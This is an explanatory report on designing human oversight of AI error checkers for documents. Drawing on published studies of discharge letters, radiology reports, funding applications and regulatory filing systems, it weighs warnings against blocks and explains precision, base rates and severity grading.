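# Warning or blocking: human oversight when an AI system flags errors in documents

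## How AI checkers and human reviewers share document work

An AI checker is a system that reads a document and flags content as wrong, missing or unsupported. Hospitals and public offices have begun to test such systems, and in some cases to use them, on documents in which mistakes can do harm. Because a flag can be wrong, somebody has to decide whether it only informs the user, requires an answer before the user goes on, or blocks the document. The right choice depends a good deal on how often the flags are right and on who else could catch an error before the document takes effect.

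### From draft to release point

A hospital discharge letter is a useful example because it has a short route and several people handle it. When a patient goes home from an English hospital, a doctor, often a junior one, writes a summary of the stay and a list of medicines to take afterwards. A pharmacist checks the list, and the pharmacy dispenses from it. A nurse compares the medicines with the list before handing them over. The letter then goes to the patient's general practitioner (GP), the family doctor who takes over the care. A document's release point is the step after which it takes effect. This letter has two release points, one when the patient leaves with the medicines and one when the GP starts to act on the summary.

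At the draft stage, only the writer can hold back the discharge letter, by not finishing it. The form provides the next check. University Hospitals Sussex (2022), in a guide to its discharge software, describes a "Complete" button that stays unavailable until the writer has filled in every mandatory field. Only then can the doctor print the letter, sign it and send it to the pharmacy. This is already a block, but a crude one, because it detects an empty field and does not detect a wrong dose. The pharmacist can send the medicines list back. The nurse can withhold medicines that do not match the list, but is much less likely to notice that the list itself is wrong. After the letter is released, the GP can only repair the damage from any remaining errors.

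In *What constitutes a high quality discharge summary?*, GPs' median estimate was that 15% of summaries contained inaccuracies that took up their practice's time, with about half an hour of work for each inaccuracy. Pharmacists do not always check the summaries, and some of the GPs had not known this. Of the roughly 40 who answered, 71% were uncomfortable using unchecked information to update their records. In the questionnaire, 59% said they would wait more than 24 hours for a letter if that guaranteed a check, although all of them named 24 hours or less as the ideal.

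An AI checker fits naturally between the draft and the signature, when the writer still has the case in mind and nobody has acted on the text. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for radiology reports. The software would run in the background on the dictated draft and show contradictions before the radiologist signs.

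### Who writes and who checks

The evidence covers two arrangements. Either a person writes and the AI checks, or the AI writes and a person checks. They go wrong in different ways, so they shouldn't be discussed together as "AI with human oversight", as they often are. If a doctor writes a letter and the checker misses an error, the letter is no worse than it would have been without the checker, provided the doctor read it as carefully as before, which is an important condition. If the AI writes the letter, any errors it makes are new, and the doctor has to find them in fluent text without flags.

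AI's performance as a checker varies enormously with the task and the set-up. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues planted common errors in 200 radiology reports. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, caught 82.7% of them, while senior radiologists caught 89.3% and a group of attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. The model took 3.5 seconds per report, and the fastest human reader took 25.1. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that language models could not update cancer guidelines to an acceptable standard but were useful as auditors. In 28 recently updated guidelines, they found a median of 16.5 language errors per document, as well as more serious errors, such as a mistake in a scoring formula that could have placed a high-risk leukaemia patient in the low-risk group.

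An AI checker performed poorly, however, in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted 39 errors, including wrong dates and swapped columns, in a table of data that a person had extracted from ten documents. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to compare the table with the originals, and it detected two of the errors. They deliberately used plain instructions without trying to optimise them, and the model is old, so the result doesn't show what a current system could do. It does suggest that a claim that "the AI checks it" is worth very little until somebody has planted errors and counted how many the AI finds.

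When AI writes the document and people review it, the AI can do worse than physicians on trust but need less editing, as two hospital studies found. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital read 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' versions and 85.3% of the AI versions; they partly trusted another 11.6% of the AI versions and rejected 3.1%. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital stays towards a quality standard, and they changed less of the AI's text (31.5%) than of their colleagues' (44.8%). The amount of editing depends as much on how polished the text is as on whether it is accurate, so a summary that needs little editing can still be one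 that a careful reader would reject.

### The four outcomes of a check

Whether an AI system or a person checks a document, the check can flag a real error, miss one, flag correct text, or let correct text pass.

Suppose a hospital sends out 1,000 discharge letters, and 50 of them contain a serious error. An AI checker finds 90% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct letters.

| | Letters with a serious error | Correct letters | All letters |
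|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 45 (error flagged) | 95 (correct text flagged) | 140 |
| No flag | 5 (error missed) | 855 (correct text passed) | 860 |
| All letters | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Three ratios come out of this table:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real errors that get a flag: 45 out of 50, or 90%. Many papers call it recall.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that mark real errors: 45 out of 140, or 32%. Medical papers usually call it positive predictive value.
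- **The base rate** is the share of documents that contain an error before anyone checks: 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

About two in three flags here are wrong, even though a checker that "finds 90% of errors" sounds like one whose flags are nearly always right. The doctor who reviews the flags can see how many are false alarms but not how many errors the checker missed, because the five missed letters look just like the 855 good ones. The checker is still useful because it narrows the search from 1,000 letters to 140, and only about 0.6% of the unflagged letters contain errors, compared with 5% of all the letters. Blocking the flagged letters would be less attractive, because it would hold back 95 good letters along with the 45 bad ones.

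Statisticians call the wrongly flagged letters false positives and the missed errors false negatives. These terms cause confusion because their meaning depends on what the author counts as "positive" and on who decides the truth. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, had language models choose which papers belong in a literature review. There a false positive is a paper that the model included and the human reviewers excluded, not a wrongly flagged error. The study treated the reviewers' decisions as correct, but in five of the 108 disagreements it tabulated, the reviewers turned out to be wrong. A flag counted as a false positive can likewise sometimes mark a real error that the human reader missed.

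### Why rare errors make for poor flags

Precision is not a fixed property of a checker. It also depends on the base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-flag rate is the share of correct documents that the checker wrongly flags, 10% in the example. If the checker stays exactly the same and only the number of bad letters changes, the results for 1,000 letters are these:

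| Letters with an error | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |

False flags come from correct letters, and when errors are rare, nearly all letters are correct. If a hospital trains its doctors to write better letters, a larger share of its checker's flags will therefore be false, and the checker will look worse even if it works as well as before.

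An AI checker's precision can be much lower on real reports, where errors are rare, than on a test set where half the reports are wrong. Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on X-ray reports that confuse left and right. In one test, they took 889 correct reports and added a copy of each with one side reversed, so half of the 1,778 reports were wrong. Precision was 97.9%. They then ran the model on 1,804 real reports from another branch of the hospital, of which 18 contained such an error, and precision fell to 21.9%. Sensitivity fell less, from 95.3% to 88.9%.

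Their percentages imply that on the real reports the model flagged 16 of the 18 errors and 57 correct reports. Its false-flag rate had risen only from about 2% to about 3%. Had it stayed at 2%, precision would still have dropped to around 31%, so the drop was mostly due to the rarity of errors. To improve precision, Weng and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the body parts and sides from the text and left the judgement to fixed rules. This found the same number of errors with only 7 wrong flags, for a precision of 69.6%.

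Kim and colleagues used only real reports, 1,000 in total, none of which a physician had marked as erroneous. With a single instruction, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced 12 right flags and 179 wrong ones, a precision of 6.3%. They then cut each report down to its findings and conclusions and added a separate step in which the model rechecked the errors it had proposed. This produced 14 right flags and 74 wrong ones, raising precision to 15.9%. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about five false alarms for every real error, which they consider too many for a busy clinic. They counted typing errors and anything they could not confirm as wrong flags, so the true precision may be somewhat higher. The sensitivity is unknown because nobody searched the unflagged reports for errors that every version had missed.

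Kim and colleagues also conclude that tests on documents full of planted errors overstate precision. Such tests measure sensitivity well, but a buyer who wants to know how often the flags will be correct in daily use needs a trial on ordinary documents, with errors at their usual low rate.

The invented 5% is not unreasonable for discharge letters, but published figures vary widely. *Medication Discrepancies in Discharge Summaries and Associated Risk Factors for Elderly Patients* cites studies from Australia, the United States and Canada that found medication errors in roughly 10–40% of discharge documents, and attributes such differences to definitions, methods and the choice of patients. *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* reports errors in 10 of 509 prescriptions (2%) written by pharmacists at a London hospital. Those prescriptions contained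 4,258 medication orders, so the same ten errors amount to 0.2% of orders.

The unit also matters for wrong flags. At 8.4 orders per prescription, a checker that wrongly flags 10% of correct orders at random would put at least one wrong flag on more than half of all prescriptions. A quoted false-flag rate should therefore specify whether it is per document or per line.

### A working case: public funding applications

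Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe a checker in real use. A Portuguese programme refunds citizens for energy-saving work on their homes, such as new windows or solar panels. It received about 80,000 applications with eleven supporting documents each, and reviewers had to complete more than 80 checks per application. GPT-4o extracts details from the invoices and certificates, and the software compares them with what the applicant entered in the form. If the form gives an invoice value of €1,323 but the invoice shows €1,254, the software labels the item "Manual Check". If the values agree, it labels the item "No Verification Needed". The software could not process the format of about 10% of the documents, and reviewers got a notice to check these by hand.

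Formally, the labels are only recommendations, and the human reviewer remains responsible for the decision. In practice, "No Verification Needed" is riskier than "Manual Check", which adds a few minutes to the reviewer's work. A reviewer who sees "No Verification Needed" may skip the item, and an error in it may well go through to payment.

The developers examined about 7,000 verification fields from 200 applications and sorted the results into five categories:

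| Category in the paper | Meaning | Share of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The output was right | 88% |
| Minor error | A slip that a reviewer sees at once, such as a misspelling | 5% |
| False positive | The system missed a real error | 0% |
| False negative | The system flagged an error where there was none | 3% |
| Reading error | The model could not read or process the file properly | 4% |

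The paper uses "false positive" for a missed error and "false negative" for a wrong flag, the reverse of the usual convention for error checkers. It does so consistently (a "positive" here seems to be an item that passes). Marques and colleagues write that they gave priority to minimising false negatives, because these add to the manual workload. This means they worked hardest at avoiding unnecessary flags, but a reader who assumes the usual convention will think they worked hardest at catching every error.

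On average, 76% of verifications needed no human intervention. The share was higher for general eligibility questions (84%) and lower for questions specific to one kind of building work (67%). The 76% average is lower than the share of outputs that were correct (88%), probably because a person still has to look at the documents when a flag is correct.

The 0% for missed errors is encouraging, but it is a share of all fields, not of the fields that contained an error. If 100 of the 7,000 fields held a real discrepancy, the system could have missed 30 of them, a sensitivity of only 70%, and the result would still round to 0%. Readers cannot work out from the published shares how many discrepancies there were.

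Reviewers completed about 20% more work after they began using the system, and the share of applicants who appealed against a decision fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, so other changes in the programme may explain part of the difference. Reviewers who had helped develop the system liked it, and many experienced reviewers who were new to it said it saved them a lot of time. Others lost confidence in it after encountering errors, most of which were minor slips or false alerts.

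## Informational alerts, required acknowledgements and blocks

A reviewer in the Portuguese funding programme could in principle approve an application without opening any of the items marked "Manual Check". Other systems would make the reviewer click on something first, or would refuse to record the approval. The easiest way to tell these designs apart is to ask what a user who disagrees with a flag has to do before the document can move on. (A user who agrees will presumably correct the text in any case.)

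An informational alert is a flag that requires nothing of the user. A required acknowledgement makes the user view or answer the flag before going ahead alone. A block stops the user from going ahead until they change the document or get someone else's permission. A doctor who has deliberately prescribed an unusually high dose in a letter can scroll past an informational alert and click or type her way through a required acknowledgement, but a block forces her to change the dose or find a colleague who is allowed to release the letter.

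### "Hard stops" in the medical literature

Most of the research is on electronic health records and uses the terms "passive alert", "soft stop" and "hard stop". TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* quotes the definitions from a review of 32 articles by Powers and colleagues (2018) at Yale University. A hard stop, which this report calls a block, either prevents the action or lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides it. A soft stop lets the user proceed after entering a reason, and a passive alert doesn't interrupt the work or require any action. These definitions don't clearly cover a pop-up that interrupts the user but asks for no reason, which this report counts as a required acknowledgement.

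Other authors define "hard stop" much more loosely. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, prescribers can close a soft stop without making any decision, and a hard stop only requires a response. A mandatory question about whether a prescription complied with the law would therefore be a hard stop, even though the prescriber could tick "yes" and carry on. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* distinguishes two kinds of hard stop, one that restricts the user and one that needs only a click. Even the TechTarget article opens with the looser sense and quotes the strict one a few paragraphs later.

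The boundaries between less restrictive alerts also vary between sources. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* describes passive alerts as ones that require acknowledgement, which most authors would call soft stops. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a hard stop may let a doctor continue after a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist. This is a block if the pharmacist can refuse, but if the doctor only has to make the call, she still decides alone and the alert is a laborious form of required acknowledgement.

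| What the user must do to go on | Names in the medical papers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passive alert | Informational alert |
| Close or acknowledge a message | Passive alert, soft stop | Required acknowledgement |
| Give an answer or a reason | Soft stop, hard stop | Required acknowledgement |
| Change the order or get a third party's permission | Hard stop | Block |

A claim that "hard stops" changed what doctors did may be based on a system that doctors could click through. Anyone comparing two such claims first has to find out what each system actually prevented.

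### Errors and warnings in filing systems

Filing systems are clearer examples because a public authority either accepts a return or sends it back. Their checks are mostly fixed rules, such as checking that a total equals the sum of its parts, and official manuals list which failures stop a filing.

National supervisors send data on banks to the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, in XBRL, a format for machine-readable business reports. Under the EBA's *XBRL Filing Rules* (2026), the consequence of breaking a rule depends on whether it says "MUST" or "SHOULD". Breaking a "MUST" rule generally leads to rejection, for example when a report does not indicate for every template whether the sender means to fill it in. "SHOULD" marks a preference under the principle of "comply or explain", and breaking such a rule does not lead to rejection. Because the EBA doesn't make acceptance depend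 on an explanation, a "SHOULD" rule produces an informational alert at most, not a required acknowledgement. These rules govern what national authorities send to the EBA. A national supervisor can turn an EBA preference into an obligation for its own banks, so the same flaw could pass in one country and stop a report in another.

The EBA also has validation rules for the figures, some of which it labels "error" and some "warning". In a question to the EBA, *Inconsistant Validation rules* (2025), the submitter described three rules that it could not satisfy together. Breaking one would raise an error, while breaking the others would raise only warnings. The submitter chose to report a negative amount, which set off a warning for several subsidiaries but avoided the error. It may have had good reasons, but a rule that blocks has more influence on what people write than one that warns, whether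 or not the rule is right.

A faulty rule does more damage when it blocks than when it only warns. In March 2026 a bank told the EBA that a check on a total was stopping one of its reports, and asked whether the formula should include a further row. The EBA replied two months later that it had already identified the matter and would consider it for a future version. According to its *Validation rules packages*, the EBA can switch rules off or on again, or change their severity, every quarter. In one list (EBA, 2025), it marks rules that it had deactivated because they were incorrect or caused IT problems, and tells supervisors not to validate data against them.

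The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives company filings through a system called EDGAR. The SEC's *Understand Messages Reported by EDGAR* (2023) says that errors suspend a submission and warnings don't. The filer has to correct a suspended submission and send it again. The SEC can also reclassify a warning as an error, or an error as a warning. According to the law firm Cooley's *SEC to Start Suspending Filings with XBRL Errors in Filing Fee Exhibits*, EDGAR was to start suspending filings on 16 March 2026 for many errors in the fee data that had previously drawn only a warning. The SEC had planned this from the start and gave filers a long phase-in period, according to JD Supra's *Remember to Double-Check Filing Fee Exhibits*. Starting with warnings seems sensible, since filers could see which mistakes they were making before those mistakes led to suspensions.

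US tax e-filing has three severities, which the IRS's *Modernized e-File (MeF) Guide for Software Developers and Transmitters* (2025) calls "Reject", "Reject and Stop" and "Alert". An invalid bank routing number causes a rejection. An alert informs the taxpayer of a condition in the return but does not cause a rejection.

There is an exception for individual returns. If a return is rejected under either of two particular rules, the taxpayer can tick a box marking it as imperfect and resubmit it without correcting the data or asking anyone's permission. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then processes the return and notifies the taxpayer of any changes it makes. A rejection under these two rules is therefore a required acknowledgement rather than a block, although it takes unusually long.

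Both American systems send their mildest messages late. EDGAR puts warnings in the message that says whether it has accepted the filing, and the IRS puts alerts in the acknowledgement of the return. By then an accepted document has already been released, and the filer can only amend it. EDGAR users can avoid this by running the same checks before they submit. A checker can also treat the same problem differently at successive steps. Oracle's *Understanding Validation Severity* describes how an administrator can set a check to stop a request, give a warning or ignore the problem, with separate settings for submission, approval and final commitment. A hospital could likewise let a doctor finish drafting a letter that contains a doubtful dose and block it only at signature.

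### Document flags in legal review

Lawyers use review software to search large collections of documents, for instance to find whose personal information a data breach has exposed. The flags in these products mostly mark files that the software couldn't process properly, so they warn about the check itself more than about the text.

Relativity's *Errors and flags* describes three types of flags in a product called PI Detect. Users cannot remove system flags, which may stop a document at a certain stage of processing. They can remove the second type, but some of the underlying problems still have consequences. For example, if two columns of a spreadsheet are labeled "Full Name", the software keeps the document out of the report on affected people. Reviewers set the third type themselves, such as "Needs Further Review", and these flags have no effect on the software.

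A related Relativity product stops analyzing a document at the first failure, so it doesn't report later ones. Relativity's *Document flags* gives the example of a file that has an unsupported type and is also too large. The software reports only the file type, so the user learns that the file is too large only after converting and resubmitting it. In tax filing, "Reject and Stop" also prevents later errors from being reported, whereas after an ordinary "Reject" the IRS keeps checking until it has finished the return or found 100 errors.

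Sometimes a system has to stop checking early. EDGAR, for example, cannot determine which requirements to check if it does not recognise the type of a submission. Users can easily take a single flag to mean a single problem, so EDGAR adds the message "May contain other errors", and the IRS returns a field that shows whether validation was complete. An AI checker that stops at page three of a contract should also report that its check was incomplete, because the absence of flags on page four otherwise looks like a clean result.

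### Hard cases

A pop-up that closes with one click is a required acknowledgement, though about the weakest kind. The document can't move forward until the user clicks, but the click doesn't prove that anyone read the message. If the pop-up fades by itself after a few seconds, it is an informational alert.

A box that requires a reason but accepts any text is also a required acknowledgement, because the user can type "n/a" and continue. It resembles a block because the software stops a user who leaves the box empty, but any entry lets the suspected error through. One rule in the IRS's *1042 Business Rules for Tax Year 2024* works this way. The IRS rejects an amended return on Form 1042 unless it contains a statement of reasonable cause, but the rule checks only that the statement is present. The box would become part of a block if a second person had to read and approve the reason before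 the document is released. It remains an acknowledgement if somebody reads the reasons a month later, although users may then write with more care.

A hold that lapses after an hour is harder to classify. Nobody can send the document for an hour, and then it goes out unchanged without anyone's permission. A user who disagrees only has to wait, so this is an informational alert with a delay, or a required acknowledgement if the user has to press "send" again. In an emergency department, the hour may still be as harmful as a block. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a near "hard stop" that led to clinically important delays in treatment, and a hospital should take the risk of similar harm into account when it considers a temporary hold. EDGAR, by contrast, deletes a suspended submission after six business days, so a filer can't get a faulty filing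 through by waiting.

Silently routing a document to a second reviewer is a block if the document waits until the reviewer releases it and the reviewer can refuse, even though the writer sees no flag and may believe the document has gone out. If the document goes out while the reviewer reads a copy, the routing is an informational alert to someone other than the writer.

An automatic correction that the user can undo fits the scale badly. If the software marks the change, the correction belongs with the informational alerts, because the document can proceed without any response from the user. If the software doesn't mark it, there is no flag. An ordinary informational alert leaves the user's text unchanged if she overlooks it, but an overlooked correction replaces her text with the software's, so a wrong flag can put an error into a correct document. A designer should therefore be more reluctant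 to correct text automatically than to comment on it, even though both belong to the lowest level. The pre-filled amounts in the North Carolina prescribing software, typically equivalent to three, five or seven days of opioids, raise a similar problem, because a prescriber who does nothing accepts them.

EDGAR also makes automatic changes to submissions, and its message labels don't reliably indicate the effect of those changes. It can replace an unrecognisable character with a circumflex (^). It labels invalid content in an unofficial PDF an "error", but removes only the PDF and accepts the rest of the submission if nothing else is wrong. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updates to EDGAR System Including New Validation Rules* describes an earlier practice in which a message beginning with "WRN", for warning, could in effect mean a block on the XBRL exhibit, because EDGAR would strip the exhibit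 from the filing and the filer then had to submit an amendment.

### Interruption and visual prominence

How noticeable a flag is and whether it interrupts the user are separate choices, although designers often make them together by using a pop-up. For example, a system can hold a document without showing the writer anything, or show a large coloured message and still let the document through.

A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wanted staff to notice an alert about anaesthetic gases with a high greenhouse effect, but did not want them to have to answer it while a patient was in serious trouble. As *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* explains, the team therefore used a coloured alert that appeared at the side of the screen during the operation. They called it "active", meaning readily visible, but in *Rationale,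 design, and implementation protocol of an electronic health record*, an "active" alert is one that interrupts. That trial protocol also has a scale from optional to mandatory, where a mandatory alert requires the user to take the recommended action or explain why not.

*Increasing efficacy of primary care-based counseling for diabetes prevention* describes a tool whose designers chose an optional alert that did not interrupt doctors, although they knew of evidence that active mandatory alerts were more effective. They thought a forced response would be too disruptive because prediabetes is a chronic condition that competes with many other concerns in a routine appointment. They accepted that they would have to make the tool useful enough for doctors to choose to open it.

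Blocks can be just as inconspicuous, like the unavailable "Complete" button in the Sussex discharge software. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions* includes three studies in which hospitals removed the option to order a certain test from the ordering system or from the clinician's list of preferences, and the screen may not show that the option ever existed. Colour is also an unreliable guide to the level, since a red alert in a checker tested in Kenyan clinics required only an acknowledgement.

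The distinction is useful when an alert fails. If users don't see it, a better position or a stronger colour may be enough. If they see it and think it is wrong, a stronger colour won't help, and forcing them to respond adds work for every false flag. In the earlier example, 95 discharge letters were wrongly flagged. With coloured notes in the margin, the doctors would have to glance at 95 notes. Pop-ups would interrupt them 95 times, and blocks would force them to make a needless change to each letter or find somebody to release it.

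## How severity classes are set

In the discharge letter example, the checker flagged 140 letters, and a hospital would be unwise to block them all. It will usually want to block only the most harmful errors and show the rest less forcefully, so it needs severity classes such as minor, major and critical. Designers often represent these classes with colours, and one colour can easily come to stand for several things at once.

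### What a red flag can mean

A designer might colour a flag red because the error would do great harm, because the checker is almost certain of it, because the user has to act within minutes, or because nobody could undo the damage later. These are separate quantities. In four invented flags, they vary almost independently:

| Flag | Harm if released | Confidence | Time left to act | Can somebody undo it? |
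|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt ward name | Negligible | Very high | Until signature | Yes |
| Penicillin for a patient who may be allergic | Possibly fatal | Low, because the record is unclear | Minutes | No |
| Invoice total €300 too high | Moderate | High | Days, until payment | Usually, by reclaiming the money |
| Test results addressed to the wrong patient | Serious | High | Until sending | No |

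With a single scale, the designer has to decide whether a definite misspelling ranks above a doubtful but possibly fatal prescription. The user also loses information, because the penicillin flag and the wrong-address flag might appear in the same red, even though the first requires checking the patient's record and the second only requires correcting the address.

How strongly to intervene depends on severity and confidence, weighed against the disruption that false flags cause. The time left determines when the flag has to appear. Reversibility determines whether the organisation can safely warn now and repair later. It is worth recording separately from harm, though it is arguably part of it, because an organisation can change it without changing the document. For example, if the accounts department waits a day before paying invoices, somebody can still stop a wrong payment, and a warning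 may be enough.

### The same error in two places

Suppose a doctor types "3 June" instead of "13 June". In the letterhead, this will probably do no harm. In a chemotherapy schedule, it could bring the next dose forward by ten days, before the patient's blood count has recovered. The error type is the same in both cases, and the checker may be equally sure of both. The letterhead error is harmless only if nothing depends on the date. If the letter asks the GP to repeat a blood test "in two weeks", a GP who counts from the printed date will test too early.

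The severity of an error depends on its context. If a hospital gives every wrong date the same severity, a critical rating will hold back letters over slips in the letterhead, while a minor rating will let a wrong chemotherapy date through with only a mild warning.

Drug-interaction alerts warn about two medicines that may harm a patient when taken together. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that an expert panel agreed severity should depend on the risk and benefit of the combination, which vary with the patient and the disease. The companies that supply the interaction databases don't have that information, so they grade a generic situation. One panellist also wanted a higher severity where doctors have an easy alternative, because they should then accept less risk. An easy alternative is a good reason to interrupt the doctor,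 but it doesn't make the combination more harmful, so I would record it separately.

### The grading procedure

The hospital should start by listing the types of error found in its past documents, using complaints, returned letters and pharmacists' corrections. It should split any type whose harm depends on where the error appears, so that "wrong date" becomes at least "wrong date in the letterhead" and "wrong date in a medication instruction".

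Clinicians then write down what would happen if the document went out with each error. They have to agree on whether to assume that someone will catch the error later, because a wrong dose looks much less serious to a clinician who expects the pharmacist to notice it. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors graded errors in 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from consultation transcripts. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if uncorrected, and otherwise minor. Assuming that nobody corrects the error overstates the harm a hospital will see, but it seems right for a checker, whose purpose is to catch what other people miss.

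Next, at least two people independently grade a sample of real errors, which they see with the surrounding text. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors, trained them and admitted only those who answered a questionnaire correctly. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled their disagreements. The pay was £5 per note, for reading about 29 sentences of note and 110 sentences of transcript, which gave the doctors little incentive to spend time on borderline cases.

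Settling disagreements produces one grade per error, but it also hides how often the raters disagreed, so the hospital should measure agreement first. The raw percentage can mislead when severe errors are rare. Suppose two raters grade 100 errors, each calls ten of them severe, and they pick the same five. They agree on 90 of the 100 errors, because both call 85 of them mild. Yet of the 15 errors that at least one rater called severe, they agree on only five. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

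kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa this low is a weak basis for a block, since a different rater would have blocked a different set of letters. The main text of Asgari and colleagues' paper gives no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell whether other doctors would classify the same errors as major or minor.

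The hospital then has to compare the grades with what happened to patients, or at least with what a clinician who knows the case would do. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only about one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the interaction or it wasn't relevant to the patient. A class in which so few alerts justify action needs a lower grade or a narrower definition.

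The last step is to keep revising the grades, as the European Banking Authority can do every quarter with its validation rules. Developers also have to give an AI checker the grades, for instance through examples in its prompt, as in a system tested in Kenyan clinics. If the model assigns grades itself, somebody should compare them with clinicians' grades on new documents.

### Working schemes

Translators, doctors and plant engineers have built severity scales. Translation reviewers use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for marking errors in translated text. Chemical plants and refineries often follow ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms.

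| Scheme | Classes | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MQM | Neutral (weight 0), minor (1), major (5), critical (25) | How far the error impairs the text for its purpose; a critical error makes it unfit for use or risks serious harm |
| Asgari and colleagues, error grade | Minor, major | Whether the error could change diagnosis or management |
| Asgari and colleagues, harm scale | Minor, significant, considerable, major, catastrophic | The injury, the expected recovery and whether it affects one patient or several |
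| Drug interactions, three tiers | Block, alert that the doctor can override, informational alert | The risk of the drug pair |
| ISA-18.2 | Usually three or four priorities | The consequence of doing nothing and the time available to respond |

An MQM reviewer chooses an error's type and severity separately, so a wrong number can be minor in one sentence and critical in another. The reviewer then adds up the severity weights to score the translation. These weights are useful for comparing translations, but they don't measure harm. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) gave major errors a weight of 5 because it offered the best balance between ranking translation systems consistently and being able to tell them apart. A block should depend on the worst error in the document rather than the total score, because 25 minor errors score as much as one critical error, yet 25 missing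 commas in a discharge letter are far less dangerous than a tenfold dose.

Asgari and colleagues' results show the problem with inferring severity from an error's type. They found hallucinations, which are statements without support in the consultation, in 191 of 12,999 note sentences and graded 84 of them (44%) as major. The notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions. A checker that displayed hallucination warnings more prominently than omission warnings would therefore give most major errors the less prominent warning.

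The paper also uses "major" in two senses. A major hallucination is one that could change treatment, but on the harm scale "major" covers outcomes as bad as the death of one patient, so a major hallucination could have a minor consequence. The safety assessment combines the harm scale with how often errors occur in the notes, not with confidence that a particular flag is right. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts, so an independent replication would be welcome.

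The average potential for harm is little help in defining the top severity class. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that the average error in summaries of 100 visits had a low potential for harm. A hospital deciding whether to block a document needs to know about the few errors with a much higher potential for harm.

Drug-interaction schemes differ in the number of classes they use, and the *Criteria* paper found no consensus on class names either. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, which compares three databases, calls for a universal framework for grading severity and evidence. Software can also merge classes that a database keeps separate. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a hospital in Baltimore whose supplier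 graded interactions as contraindicated, severe, intermediate or mild. The hospital's software merged the top two classes, which would have made it hard to block only contraindicated combinations.

The industrial scheme is the only one in the table that includes time. Under ISA-18.2, a condition warrants an alarm only if it requires a timely response from the operator, and a serious consequence minutes away gets a higher priority than an equally serious one hours away. Document checkers could also consider time, for instance by treating a doubtful dose more strictly at signature than in a draft. Alarm priority does not include confidence, because plant alarms mostly come from instrument readings that cross a set limit, whereas an AI checker's flag is a judgement that may be wrong.

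### Do tiers change what people do?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*. They compared one hospital that sorted its interaction alerts into tiers with another that didn't. Paterno and colleagues analysed 71,350 alerts, 31,876 of them at the tiered hospital. A slide titled *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* gives these results:

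| Severity | Accepted at the tiered hospital | Accepted at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, most severe | 100% (block) | 34% (no block) |
| Level 2 | 29% | 11% |

The 100% acceptance rate at the tiered hospital is very weak evidence of whether doctors took the alerts more seriously. A level 1 alert there blocked the doctor from ordering the combination, so acceptance had to be 100%. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* summarises the result as 100% acceptance with alert categories and 34% without them, but leaves out the block.

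Level 2 is a fairer test of tiering, and the difference there is still large. The slide's explanation is lower alert fatigue, because the tiered hospital interrupted its doctors less often. If so, the benefit came from not interrupting doctors about trivial interactions, and the labels on the other alerts may have had little to do with it. Other differences between the two hospitals may also have affected the result.

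Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later replaced outpatient software that blocked the most dangerous drug combinations with a commercial system that let doctors override every interaction alert. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. This wasn't a clean test either, because doctors now received six times as many interrupting alerts and the top tier contained different drugs. Still, the old 100% probably didn't reflect much respect for the top tier itself.

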